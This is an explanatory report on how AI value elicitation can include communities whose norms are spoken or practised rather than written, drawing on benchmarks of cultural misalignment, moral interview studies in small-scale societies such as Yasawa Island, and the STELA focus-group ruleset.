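# Including communities whose norms are spoken or practised, not written, in AI value elicitation

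## Norms that leave little written trace, and how AI models acquire values

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. People ask chat assistants built on these models about money, marriage, illness and quarrels with neighbours. Answering such questions requires some idea of how people ought to behave, and assistants learn most of this from things people have written. Value elicitation means finding out what people think an AI system should and should not do, so that their views can shape the system. Common methods, such as online surveys and rating tasks, also depend on reading and writing.

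A norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group follow and expect one another to follow. Many communities pass on their norms through speech and practice, and they may hold members to a detailed set of norms while writing hardly anything about them. This leaves little text from which a model can learn the norms, or against which anyone can check its answers.

### Where values enter a model

Human judgements about right and wrong reach a language model through the text it first learns from, the ratings people give its answers, the rules its developers write, and the tests they run on it.

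In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in text from the web, books and other sources. It picks up what is polite indirectly, from patterns such as which acts writers apologise for and which they mock. A community that writes little supplies few of these patterns, so most of what a model learns about it comes from outsiders who wrote about it. Well-documented languages can have gaps too. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, point out that in most Indian languages everyday speech differs a good deal from the formal variety that schools teach, and that training text comes mostly from the formal variety. Kannada speakers in Bengaluru and Dharwad, for example, use different words for money. They add that most models learn from translations of English datasets gathered mainly in cities.

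Next, developers collect preference ratings by showing people two or more answers to the same question and asking which is better, then adjust the model towards the answers that raters favour. People who are never asked to rate answers have no influence on the result, and Madva and colleagues count lopsided user feedback, alongside lopsided text, as a cause of uniform answers. Recruiting more raters is only part of the solution. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, argue that a preference mixes agreement about values with other things a rater may like, such as fluency or factual accuracy, and that it only ranks the answers on offer. If the proper advice in some community is to take a dispute to one's mother's brother, and neither answer mentions him, the rater can pick the less bad answer, but the rating won't record the community's advice.

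Developers also write rulesets, which are lists of principles, sometimes called constitutions, that they train or tell a model to follow. A ruleset can include a norm only as a written sentence. A community whose norms are spoken or practised has no such document, so somebody must first turn its talk or habits into general statements, and whoever drafts them decides which exceptions to keep.

Evaluations are the last point at which values enter a model. Developers fix the faults that tests reveal, so the choice of tests affects whose complaints they address. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object that cultural benchmarks often come from ready-made lists of facts and values, so a model counts as "culturally aligned" if its output resembles the list. Such benchmarks cannot score a model on a community that has no list. Automatic scoring can also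 hide faults. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, had 19 people from five African communities score AI-generated illustrated stories about their own communities from 0 to 100, and then had five models score the same stories. For the Luo of western Kenya, the models' scores correlated closely with the people's (0.82 to 0.89). For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the models scored the stories 35 to 45 points higher than the people did, so a developer with only the automatic scores would have seen nothing to fix.

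These losses compound. When pretraining text contains little about a community's norms, an answer that fits those norms is less likely to appear among the candidates. Raters cannot choose an answer that is missing, and if nobody has written a test for those norms, testing will not reveal the gap.

### How well current models reflect thinly documented cultures

Earlier research found that models' answers lean towards the values of the rich, English-speaking world. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a comparison of five GPT models with international values surveys. All five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought later versions' answers closer to the local survey results for 71 to 81% of countries, but some of the default lean towards Western values remained.

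Newer models still understate how much norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) used a survey in which people in 90 societies rated the acceptability of 150 everyday scenarios. The researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate each society's average rating, then repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. For many scenarios they also did poorly at identifying which societies were stricter, though they did better on kissing, flirting and other matters that people may find vulgar. Estimates were only somewhat more accurate for more developed societies, and the models understated variation nearly everywhere. This suggests that a thin written record is not the whole problem, since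 one would then expect a large gap between well-documented and poorly documented societies. Asking in the local language helped only modestly.

*AfriNORM* (2026), a test of reasoning about norms in African cultures, is a partial counterexample. When the questions about Yorùbá norms were in English, Llama 3.1 8B got 85.94% right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 95.38% and GPT-5 98.46%. Performance dropped when the questions were in Yorùbá, and for one model a measure of confusion rose from 4.69% to 38.46%. So a model can have a fair amount of information about a people in English and fail to use it when one of them asks in their own language. This was a pilot, however, and the percentages are consistent with a set of only about 65 questions, where one answer changes the score by about 1.5 points. Yorùbá also has tens of millions of speakers, along with newspapers and novels, so it is an easier case than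 a language with little written material.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its method. Igbo has roughly 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria and a strong oral tradition. The benchmark scores the quality of a model's Igbo separately from whether the content is true to Igbo life, and fluency is a poor guide to cultural accuracy.

*CCBENCH* (2026) tested models with health questions from invented users whose writing showed their cultural norms only indirectly. With Afghan and Nepali users, the models adapted their manner of speaking more readily than they took account of cultural practices. The reverse was true with Māori users, whom the models accommodated best overall. The paper attributes the Māori result to explicit, distinctive cultural markers that surface clearly in conversation. If that is right, the size of a people matters less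 than how visibly its practices appear in writing.

All these studies concern groups for which somebody could assemble an answer key. None covers a community of a few thousand people with a mostly spoken language. The error for such a community has not been measured, but it is unlikely to be smaller than for the groups studied.

### Four reasons for a thin written record

Engineers tend to call all such cases "low-resource", meaning that a language lacks the data for building technology. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, repeats the complaint that this label covers both Tamil, which has 75 million speakers and written texts going back thousands of years, and Cree, which has 75,000 speakers and few written texts. Norms can be missing from the record for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

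Some norms go unwritten because people rarely write the language. About 2,000 people speak Kunwinjku, in western Arnhem Land in the far north of Australia. It is an oral vernacular, a local language used mainly in speech. With outsiders, its speakers use a contact language, a language shared with people beyond the community, in this case Aboriginal English. Bird and Yibarbuk (2024) describe one of the community's norms in *Centering the Speech Community*. Dean Yibarbuk, a senior elder, does not mind white visitors calling him "Dean" in town. Out on the land, they should call him Bulanj, his name in the local kinship system, or use a word for how they are related, such as *ngadjadj* (uncle). Calling out "Dean" there is rude, "like pointing at someone". He explains the rule easily, in English. It is unwritten only because the community has no habit of writing such things down, so the remedy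 is to listen and record, in the vernacular or the contact language. Pressing people to write can backfire. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Bird reports that a recent spelling standard for Kunwinjku had left people afraid of making mistakes on paper.

In other places the language has plenty of text, but some of its speakers cannot read it. In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, Maurya (2026) asked women with little schooling in rural northern India, among other questions, whether they may usually leave the house alone if they need to. A woman there can say in Hindi what her family expects of her, but other people wrote the Hindi that is online, so a model trained on all of it may still have nothing from her. She needs a way to answer aloud. Speech technology for Hindi already exists, so nobody has to devise a spelling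 or document the language first, though this may not be true of regional dialects.

Tacit norms, which people keep to in practice but seldom or never put into words, are harder to elicit. Literate city-dwellers have as many as anyone; few could state the rule for where to stand in a half-full lift. While learning how to address people in Arnhem Land, Bird made a prototype phone app that began with a portrait photo of each new acquaintance, but he found that taking one was too uncomfortable. It took another year for him and Yibarbuk to realise that a selfie of two people, which locals took all the time, would do the job without making anyone feel captured. Nothing in their account suggests that anybody ever stated a rule about portraits. Recording speech doesn't help when people can't readily put a norm into words, and if asked about it directly they may shrug or invent a principle. It works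 better to discuss concrete cases, watch what people do, or have them talk through their disagreements. Ochieng and colleagues had members of each community discuss the stories they had scored differently, and unspoken expectations came out as they argued.

Finally, a community may choose not to publish some of what it knows. When Bird recorded residents of one Arnhem Land settlement talking about the places around them, he asked each speaker beforehand not to disclose secret knowledge. Someone showing a visitor round such a place may explain how to behave there but stop where the secret part begins. Collecting more data won't fill this gap, because it is deliberate. A developer can ask who has the authority to decide what is shared, accept the answer, and build a system that sends people to the community when a question falls in the gap. This silence is easy to confuse with the silence of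 individuals under pressure. Maurya cites research in which Indian women avoid talking about reproductive decisions for fear of gossip or of their husbands. Some of them might speak if they had privacy, but privacy would not give an elder a reason to reveal a secret ceremony.

One place can have several of these at once, as the Arnhem Land examples do, and then it takes several remedies.

### How many languages, how many readers

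Two figures often serve as proxies for the size of the problem. Bird divides the world's languages into about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling and widespread literacy, and about 6,500 oral vernaculars. UNESCO puts the number of people without basic literacy at 739 million.

Bird and Yibarbuk take their language count from Ethnologue, a catalogue of living languages that grades each one by how firmly institutions support it and whether children still learn it. They set their cutoff below the languages with an established place in education.

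| Grade in Ethnologue | Number of languages | Median population |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional (levels 0 to 4) | 490 | 277,000 for educational languages, up to 263 million for international ones |
| Oral: developing (5) | 1,637 | 34,100 |
| Oral: vigorous (6a) | 1,963 | 12,900 |
| Oral: threatened (6b) | 1,641 | 2,800 |
| Oral: children no longer learn them (7 to 9) | 1,437 | 1,500 or fewer |

The oral rows add up to 6,678 languages, though the label "oral" fits some of them only loosely. About a quarter are graded "developing", which means they have some literature. *Not always about you* (Liu, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Ethnologue's description of this grade, in which standardised literature is "being used by some though not yet widespread or sustainable". Another 330 are dormant, with no fluent speakers left whose norms anyone could record in the language.

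The count also doesn't show how many people's norms are missing. Half of the "vigorous" languages have fewer than 12,900 speakers, and most speakers of small languages also use a larger one, so a language can be missing from the text even when its speakers are represented there in English, Spanish or Hindi. Even the total of about 7,000 languages depends on where one draws boundaries. Madva and colleagues put the minor languages, dialects and creoles of India alone at more than 19,000. Bird himself doubts that local speech divides into neatly bounded units, although the count relies on them. The division still supports the rough claim that most languages have no established written use.

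The literacy figure does count people, but it sets a very low bar. Under the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), a person counts as literate if they can read, understand and write a short, simple sentence about daily life. The data come from censuses and household surveys, in which the person, or someone else in the household, typically just reports whether they can read. Some countries give a short test instead, according to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026). Because many countries have no recent data, the Institute uses a statistical model to estimate regional and global totals. According to *SDG 4.6.2*, a 2025 presentation by the Institute's Silvia Montoya, 112 countries had adult literacy data for the decade from 2015, down from 132 in the decade from 1995. Many of the gaps are in Europe and Northern America, where nearly everyone can read and governments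 have stopped measuring literacy. The gaps in Oceania are more worrying, because only 28% of its countries have data and literacy outside Australia and New Zealand is much lower.

In 2024, the adult literacy rate was 88% worldwide and 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The 739 million adults who are not literate, two-thirds of them women, live mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* (2025). The UN's development agency still used the 739 million figure in *The words that change lives* (September 2026).

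The figure of 739 million is in one respect too low as a count of people who drop out of value elicitation. Someone who can write one simple sentence counts as literate, but may be unable to fill in a job application, let alone compare two long chatbot answers. As a count of people whose culture is missing from text, the figure wrongly includes many who cannot read but speak Hindi or another language with an enormous written record. It also leaves some people out, because the definition doesn't specify which language a person reads. A Kunwinjku speaker who reads English counts as literate, though this does nothing to document her community's norms. The two figures describe different populations that partly overlap, so it makes no sense to add them together or substitute one for the other.

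### Three routes and two risks

People who try to close the gap have so far taken three main approaches. One is participatory deliberation, in which people discuss a question together, with information and a moderator, before stating a view. They can use any language the group shares, and nobody needs to write. The focus groups that Ochieng and colleagues ran come close to this. After scoring stories alone, the members of each community met three times for about two hours. They first discussed stories they had agreed on, then those that had divided them, and finally looked back across the whole set. They could revise their interpretations along the way.

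Speech-first collection means gathering answers or recordings by voice, so that people can take part without reading or writing. Maurya used automated phone calls and a web page that played speech, while Bird walked around with a lapel microphone and a field recorder. Collectors may keep the recordings as sound, or they may transcribe them, translate them and code them into categories. Each of those steps adds another person's or program's interpretation of what the speaker said.

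In proxy annotation, someone outside the community, or a model, supplies the judgements that its members would give. Researchers call people who label data about their own group in-group annotators, and people who label data about another group out-group annotators. Proxies are attractive when members are few, distant or expensive to reach. Yao and colleagues find that current projects rely on language-model simulations of members, on a handful of cultural experts, or on a single averaged profile of a whole culture.

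Misrepresenting a community means attributing to it a view its members do not hold, or hiding disagreement among them, which can happen without any false statement. Yao and colleagues collected value judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that estimates of a culture's values shifted when they restricted the sample to particular subgroups. Models simulating the same populations produced a narrower spread of values than the people did, and leaned towards some subgroups.

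Extraction is taking knowledge or data from a community so that others gain the benefit and the control. Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, writes that after generations of exploitation Indigenous people often respond badly to the idea that their languages are "data ready for the taking", and warns that technologists who treat Indigenous knowledge as a commodity may disenfranchise the local people with authority over it. He has since argued more broadly against extractive language technology. Data sovereignty, the opposing claim, is a people's authority over the collection, storage and use of data about them or from them. Even a faithful, correctly transcribed recording can be extractive if it ends up on a server where the speaker's community has no say over who uses it.

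## Moral interviews in small-scale societies

For decades, anthropologists and psychologists have asked people about right and wrong in spoken interviews, often in villages where few people write much. Their studies, though not intended to shape AI systems, are the best evidence on whether a spoken question can capture an unwritten norm. Anyone who wants to collect spoken norms will need similar methods.

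### A story, a question and a scale

Researchers usually use a vignette, a story of a few sentences in which somebody does something questionable. They adapt the details to local life and translate the story, and an interviewer reads it aloud. The listener then says how good or bad the act was, typically by choosing one of five points between "very bad" and "very good". The listener doesn't have to read or write, and because everyone hears nearly the same story, researchers can compare answers from different places.

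In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) checked carefully that people had understood. They told seven stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies (in Bolivia, Ecuador, Fiji, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea), a Ukrainian village and urban California. In one story a man steals a stranger's money; in others he beats his wife without provocation, cheats a customer in the market or bribes a witness to lie. The interviewer quizzed each listener on the story and reread it if any answer was wrong, though 96.4% passed first time. Listeners then rated the act by pointing to a mark on a printed line. The interviewer also asked what the act would do to the man's reputation, to check that by "bad" listeners meant morally bad and not just unfortunate.

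The interviewer then asked how bad the act would be if a local authority had said it was "not bad", if it had happened long ago, or if it had happened far away in another society. In all seven places, people judged the acts less harshly when they were distant in time or space. An authority's approval softened judgements in four places, with weaker trends in the same direction in the other three. These results count against an influential psychological theory that adults regard moral rules as binding on everyone at all times, whatever the authorities say. The design leaves some room for doubt, because everyone heard the variations in the same order straight after giving a first rating, and people who hear much the same question four times may think their answer ought to change. Still, each rating applies to the circumstances of its story, so turning "it was very bad of him to cheat that stranger"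 into a rule for all times and places adds something that the villagers did not say.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, used the same format to test whether people everywhere judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale. Each person heard four stories, about theft, hitting, a poisoned village well and forbidden food. In one version of the theft story, a man takes someone else's bag on purpose, and in another he mistakes it for his own. Other versions left out his intention and gave him either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

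Across all ten societies, intention or motive multiplied the odds of a one-step harsher judgement by about five. The factor was about 20 for the theft story, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for forbidden food. The effect was strongest in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, and was not significant overall among the Himba, who are herders in Namibia, or on Yasawa Island in Fiji.

A second set of stories, all about a man who hits someone, tested possible excuses. Self-defence reduced the blame in every society, and so did the need to reach a bucket to put out a fire. A history of mental illness, or an honest mistake about whether a fight was real, reduced it considerably in Los Angeles but not at all on Yasawa. A sincere belief in hitting weak people to toughen them up did not reduce it in any society. An interviewer who had used only the first set of stories could have wrongly concluded that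 people on Yasawa took no interest in why a man acts.

Ratings also leave out people's reasons. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, recorded these almost by chance when they posed the trolley problem in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in a Nicaraguan forest reserve. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In a harsher version, he has to push a large man into its path. Since the village has no trolleys, the researchers also wrote versions with stampeding cattle, in which the bystander closes a gate or pushes a man off a fence.

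In the first study, with 95 adults, 93.5% would have pulled the trolley switch and 78.1% would have pushed the man. In the cattle version, 93.9% would have closed the gate and 62.1% would have pushed. In an earlier online survey covering 42 countries, about 81% favoured pulling the switch and 51% favoured pushing. In the second study, 120 adults rated the bystander's choice to sacrifice one person, and in every version at least 60% called it good or very good.

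Of these 120 people, 85.8% volunteered at least one comment, though nobody had asked them to explain their answers. Most comments weighed one death against five. Others raised matters that philosophers seldom mention, such as the labour of burying five people, the small number of Mayangna in the world, and the children who would be left without fathers. One elderly person said the dead man's family would try to kill whoever had sacrificed him. Researchers who took the puzzle to the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, had used the same fear to explain why the Yali hardly ever agreed to sacrifice the one. Anyone drafting a ruleset from the ratings alone could mistake a Yali refusal for the principle that one must never kill an innocent person, when it may be a calculation about revenge.

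The answers also changed between rounds. Among villagers who took part in two rounds of the first study, usually at least a week apart, the share who said they would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. Many heard a different version the second time, which may explain part of the shift, but Winking and Koster concede that the shift casts doubt on the measure.

### Accidents on Yasawa Island

People on Yasawa live by fishing and gardening, in villages of 70 to 150 adults under a hereditary chief. They hold that nobody can really know another person's thoughts and that it is improper to discuss them. Anthropologists call this "opacity of mind" and have described similar norms elsewhere in the Pacific. The norm is a poor fit for a method in which a stranger tells a story, including what a man in it was thinking, and asks the listener to judge him.

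McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, compared 151 Yasawans with 561 Canadians and Americans and with 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India as indentured labourers. Like Yasawans, Indo-Fijians live under Fiji's government and rely heavily on kin, but they have no norm against discussing thoughts. Participants judged accidents, in which a man causes harm without meaning to, and failed attempts, in which he means to cause harm but causes none. People who care more about bad intentions than about damage should find the failed attempt worse than the accident.

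On a five-point scale, Indo-Fijians rated failed attempts 0.85 points worse than accidents, and North Americans rated them 0.50 points worse. Yasawans rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts. They also rated accidents 0.66 points worse than Indo-Fijians did and 0.37 points worse than North Americans did, though some of that difference may come from how each group uses the scale. Yasawans still gave intentions some weight, rating deliberate harm 0.29 points worse than accidental harm.

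The stories made clear which harms were accidental. But when the interviewer asked, as a check, whether the man had acted on purpose or by accident, Yasawans on average chose the middle of the scale, while the other groups leaned towards "accident". The islanders may doubt that harm is ever quite accidental; McNamara and colleagues mention local beliefs that sorcery causes some illnesses and deaths. Or they may have been avoiding saying what another man was thinking, as good manners require. Either way, they were not judging quite the same event as the Canadians.

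A second experiment, with 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students, tested whether the habit of thinking about minds explained the difference. Before each story, participants listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from them. The Yasawans answered about ancestor spirits instead in half of their sessions. Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse after listing thoughts than after listing actions, and almost one point more deserving of punishment. Their ratings of accidents did not change significantly, and neither did any of the Canadians' ratings.

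The experiment had no group without a list, so it can't show whether thinking about thoughts raised the ratings or thinking about actions lowered them. The difference between the two peoples' responses was statistically significant for badness but not for punishment. Even so, a few minutes of talk beforehand determined whether Yasawans thought the failed attempt deserved more punishment than the accident or about the same, and it is hard to say which answer a record of their norms should contain. The Canadians' answers seemed to change less, but McNamara and colleagues suspect this is because North Americans think about minds so constantly that the prompt added nothing.

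In the first experiment, interviewers asked some participants what God would think of each act, as well as what they thought themselves. The original analysis treated this as a background detail that made no significant difference. McNamara, Senanayake and colleagues (2021), in *God's mind on morality*, analysed the two sets of interviews separately. Yasawans who heard the questions about God rated accidents 0.40 of a point worse than failed attempts, while those who did not hear them rated the two the same. In North America the questions had the opposite effect and made people harsher on failed attempts. So the finding that Yasawans think an accident is worse than a failed attempt holds only for interviews in which God came up. Without the questions about God, North Americans still condemned failed attempts more than accidents, so the two societies differed, but by less than the original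 finding suggested.

The questions about punishment may also have introduced a foreign way of thinking about wrongdoing. In the Fijian ritual of *i soro*, or surrender, a wrongdoer can repair relations with the people he has harmed without any inquiry into his motives. The main questions were how bad the act was and whether the man deserved reward or punishment, and none of the scales covered what he or his family should do next. If islanders expect someone who causes an accident to make amends, a mark near "punish" may have been the closest answer available.

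Some critics think such studies measure very little. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, Sperber (2016) argued that the ten-society study's terms "bad" and "punishment" may not mean the same thing everywhere. He also suggested that the Yasawans, whose ratings hardly varied between stories, may have thought that the right way to answer was to point to the middle of the line. He added that the theft story takes place among strangers, while nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else, and that earlier fieldwork had found islanders more relaxed about stealing from tourist resorts than from fellow villagers.

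The suggestion about the middle of the line can't be the whole explanation, because the same islanders did excuse self-defence. The objection about strangers is harder to answer. Clark Barrett, who led the study, replied that ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose and fell together, as they should if people were making moral judgements. He added that experienced ethnographers had worked on the translations at every site. But he would say definitively only that "this is what you get when you ask the questions we asked".

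In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) later argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions, because the same people weigh intentions in some matters and ignore them in others. In parts of Madagascar, villagers believe that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related. But intentions matter a great deal to them when someone kills a neighbour's chicken. An accident calls for an apology and compensation, while a deliberate killing goes before the village assembly. Americans also disregard intentions in some matters, such as speeding.

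Barrett and Saxe also draw on fieldwork among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, who say that nobody can know another's mind partly to warn that people lie about their intentions. This warning implies that they care about intentions. Nobody has shown that Yasawans mean the same thing, but if they do, describing Fijians in a ruleset as judging by results would misrepresent Yasawans, even though the description would be based on published averages.

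### Knowing how and knowing that

All these interviews assume that people can report their norms if asked in the right way, but people often can't report tacit norms. In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A child who has learned chess by watching others can make only legal moves and protest at illegal ones, yet be unable to recite the rules.

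Ryle argued that skill cannot consist in consulting a rule before each action. Consulting a rule can itself be done well or badly, so doing it well would require consulting a further rule, and so on endlessly. Some later philosophers, notably Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, so someone who can ride a bicycle knows, of a certain way of moving, that it is a way to ride. The dispute changes little for an interviewer, because on either view a woman may know exactly how to behave at a funeral but be unable to state the rule when a visitor asks for it.

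People can also confidently state a rule they don't follow. English speakers will say that people should give thanks for help, and they drill their children to do it. In *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018) filmed everyday life in homes and communities where people spoke one of eight languages, and picked out the moments when somebody asked for something and got it. They counted any sign of appreciation, including a nod or a word like "sweet". English speakers gave one after 18 of 124 granted requests (14.5%). The average across the eight languages was 5.5%, and speakers of Cha'palaa, in Ecuador, gave none in 96 cases.

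The recordings covered only informal interactions, mostly between people who knew each other well, and English speakers may well thank shopkeepers more often. At home, they seem more likely to follow a rule something like "carry on, and help in your turn", which Floyd and colleagues describe as the general pattern across languages, than to believe they should say thank you and constantly fail to do so. People usually mind when someone breaks a norm, and families do not generally take offence every time someone accepts the salt in silence. An interviewer who asked about thanking would instead record the rule that people should say thank you.

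Vignettes help with this to some extent, because reacting to a case takes less self-knowledge than stating a principle, just as the chess-playing child can protest at a bad move. Questions about general values are further from practice. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) argue that the effect of a value on what someone does depends heavily on the situation. The form of the question matters too. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, cites a comparison of two ways of asking people how far their god cares about morality. One used a ready-made scale, and the other asked people to list freely what angers the god. Even the same person's answers to the two showed no clear sign of agreement.

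### Checking talk against conduct

Watching people avoids many of these problems but has its own. A researcher can record a thousand requests for salt but is unlikely to see a rare act such as poisoning a well. What people do also depends on what they can afford and what others will let them get away with, so a man who gives money whenever a cousin asks may be doing it out of generosity or because he can't refuse.

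Researchers use behavioural games to try to get round this. In the simplest, the Dictator Game, a player receives some money, often a few hours' wages or more, and decides in private how much to give to someone else. Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) defend such games in *Preferences and constraints* because it is much easier to say one always shares than to give up half a day's wages. The money comes from the researcher, so poverty is less of an obstacle to giving, and nobody else learns who gave what.

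In the classic games, players also don't know who the other player is. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* notes that in many communities people rarely deal with anyone whose identity and family ties they don't know, so players have to guess what the game is supposed to resemble. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that earlier studies in small-scale societies had found little connection between play in anonymous games and cooperation in daily life. In its own study, players knew who would receive the resources, as they would in a hunter-gatherer camp, and their play did match how they cooperated in daily life.

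Matthew Gervais designed games of this kind for Yasawa. He laid out photographs of people from the player's own community and let the player give them coins, take coins from them or pay to reduce what those people got. Players said they wanted to help the "weak" and punish "moneyheads", which matched what Gervais had seen in the villages. His players were two to three times as likely to connect the game with their own lives as people in neighbouring communities who played the anonymous versions.

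They were also more punitive than his fieldwork had led him to expect, presumably because nobody would find out. This limits how well games can check interviews. A norm is something people expect of one another, and what a man does to a rich neighbour in secret may be exactly what the norm is meant to prevent. If a player's private choices contradict what he says in public, his public statement may be the better guide to the norm.

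The same point is also the best defence of using stated judgements. Someone who cheats at market but condemns cheating is still a reliable source on the rule against it. A model that learned only from conduct would learn people's lapses along with their standards, and most people asking for advice presumably want the standards. Whether a recorded standard should bind an AI system is a separate question. A gap between what people say and what they do therefore doesn't discredit an interview, but researchers need to find out whether people are breaking a rule they hold or describing one they don't. It helps to see whether anybody objects when the rule is broken.

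To make this possible, Sperber proposed that ethnographers first find out, in each place, whether people judge any harms the same way when they are accidental as when they are deliberate, and then design experiments based on what they learned. Researchers would compare societies only after that. Barrett welcomed the idea. Earlier in the exchange, he had explained that researchers must trade off gathering systematic data from many places against understanding any one result in detail, and that his team had deliberately chosen to gather data widely.

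Value elicitation for an AI system mostly doesn't face this choice. A developer who wants to serve Yasawans needs to know what they expect of one another and doesn't need to rank them against Canadians, so the interviewer doesn't have to use a story about strangers, a five-point line or a question about punishment. It would make more sense to ask who went to whom after a real accident that everyone remembers, what they brought, and whether people thought it was enough. An interviewer who stays in the village can then see what happens after the next accident and, if it differs from what people said, ask them why. An automated voice survey can't make this check because it collects only what callers say.

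## Group deliberation: focus groups in the United States and polls in Uganda

Some norms only become apparent when members of a group disagree about a case, which individual interviews don't allow. This is the main reason to try participatory deliberation. The risk is that discussion changes the views it is supposed to reveal, or that the most confident people end up speaking for everyone.

Google DeepMind used focus groups in the United States to write rules for chatbots, but participants had to speak fluent English and answer a survey beforehand. In Uganda, researchers asked farmers about landslides, floods and family size instead of AI. They did everything aloud, and about two-thirds of the farmers had no more than primary schooling.

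### How STELA turned talk into rules

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, wanted to know what people from historically marginalised groups in the United States object to in a chatbot, and how rules based on their objections would differ from the rules developers write. They chose women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

To give the groups something to discuss, experts on hate speech listed themes for each group, such as the insinuation that Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers then had a language model write both sides of conversations in which a user leads a chatbot into an inappropriate answer on each theme. The model produced hundreds of dialogues per theme, and the researchers read them until they found at least one that was neither harmless nor grossly offensive, which they sometimes shortened or reworded. In one dialogue,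 a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says he is probably eligible, then reverses its answer because his five years in industry mean that he is "no longer considered underprivileged".

Between December 2022 and March 2023, 44 people discussed these dialogues in eight 90-minute video sessions, two for each group. Beforehand, each participant rated the appropriateness of six to nine dialogues on a seven-point scale and gave reasons. A professional moderator led a discussion of each dialogue, and participants then rated it again without seeing one another's ratings. In each group's first session, the moderator also asked what the dialogues had missed, and the researchers used the answers to choose dialogues for the second session. Each participant received $150.

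Two of the researchers then separately drafted rules from the participants' complaints and suggestions, and compared their drafts. They kept even the rules that only one of them had drafted, and merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38. Four outside experts compared the rules with quotations from the participants to check that the wording was faithful. A further review checked the rules against the law and human rights principles, but Bergman and colleagues left its suggestions out of the published ruleset.

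A written rule can lose the meaning and context of the remark it is based on. When a participant complained that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers drafted the rule "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." The rule extends a complaint about one answer in one conversation to every answer for every user. It also replaces "mean" with "rude", though a polite answer can still be mean. Someone reading the rule cannot tell what the chatbot had said or whether the rest of the group agreed. Anyone who later rates answers against it will have to decide what counts as judgemental, and will probably use their own community's standards.

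Merging the rules changed them further. The Latino sessions had produced a rule against making assumptions about users and their preferences. The rule from the women's sessions was only against "too many" assumptions, and the one from the Southeast Asian sessions mentioned only preferences. The researchers combined all three into a rule that dropped the women's allowance for some assumptions. Under the merged rule, a chatbot should not assume "any qualities about the user", such as identity, preferences or intentions, unless the user has stated them.

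This rule could cause trouble in communities where good manners depend on whom one is talking to. People in Arnhem Land use kinship names, for example, and many languages have special forms of address for elders. A chatbot that is not allowed to guess a user's age or standing has to ask or address everyone the same way. The rule suits Americans who dislike being stereotyped, but there is no sign that anyone in the sessions was thinking about forms of address.

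Sometimes the rule omits a fact that a participant raised. In another dialogue, the chatbot said that African Americans are underrepresented in the technology industry because fewer of them have computers and internet access, which it attributed to "socio-economic factors". One participant called this "partly correct", but objected that it ignored how states "don't provide the same services to black schools". The closest rules that Bergman and colleagues quote are to note when an issue is nuanced and to suggest useful resources, and a model could follow both without mentioning the schools.

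The researchers kept the quotations, so they could restore some of this detail. But experts checked the wording, and participants did not propose rules or fully control what the study produced, so Bergman and colleagues describe the process as not fully participatory. They also say it was not fully deliberative, because nobody asked the groups to agree on how a chatbot should behave.

### What the 38 rules emphasised

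Bergman and colleagues compared their ruleset with those that developers had published for the models Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. They sorted the rules into ten categories, and a rule could fall into more than one, so the 38 STELA rules received 47 labels. Five of the categories appear below, as shares of each ruleset's labels.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
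| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Rights-respecting | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Number of labels | 47 | 82 | 24 | 15 |

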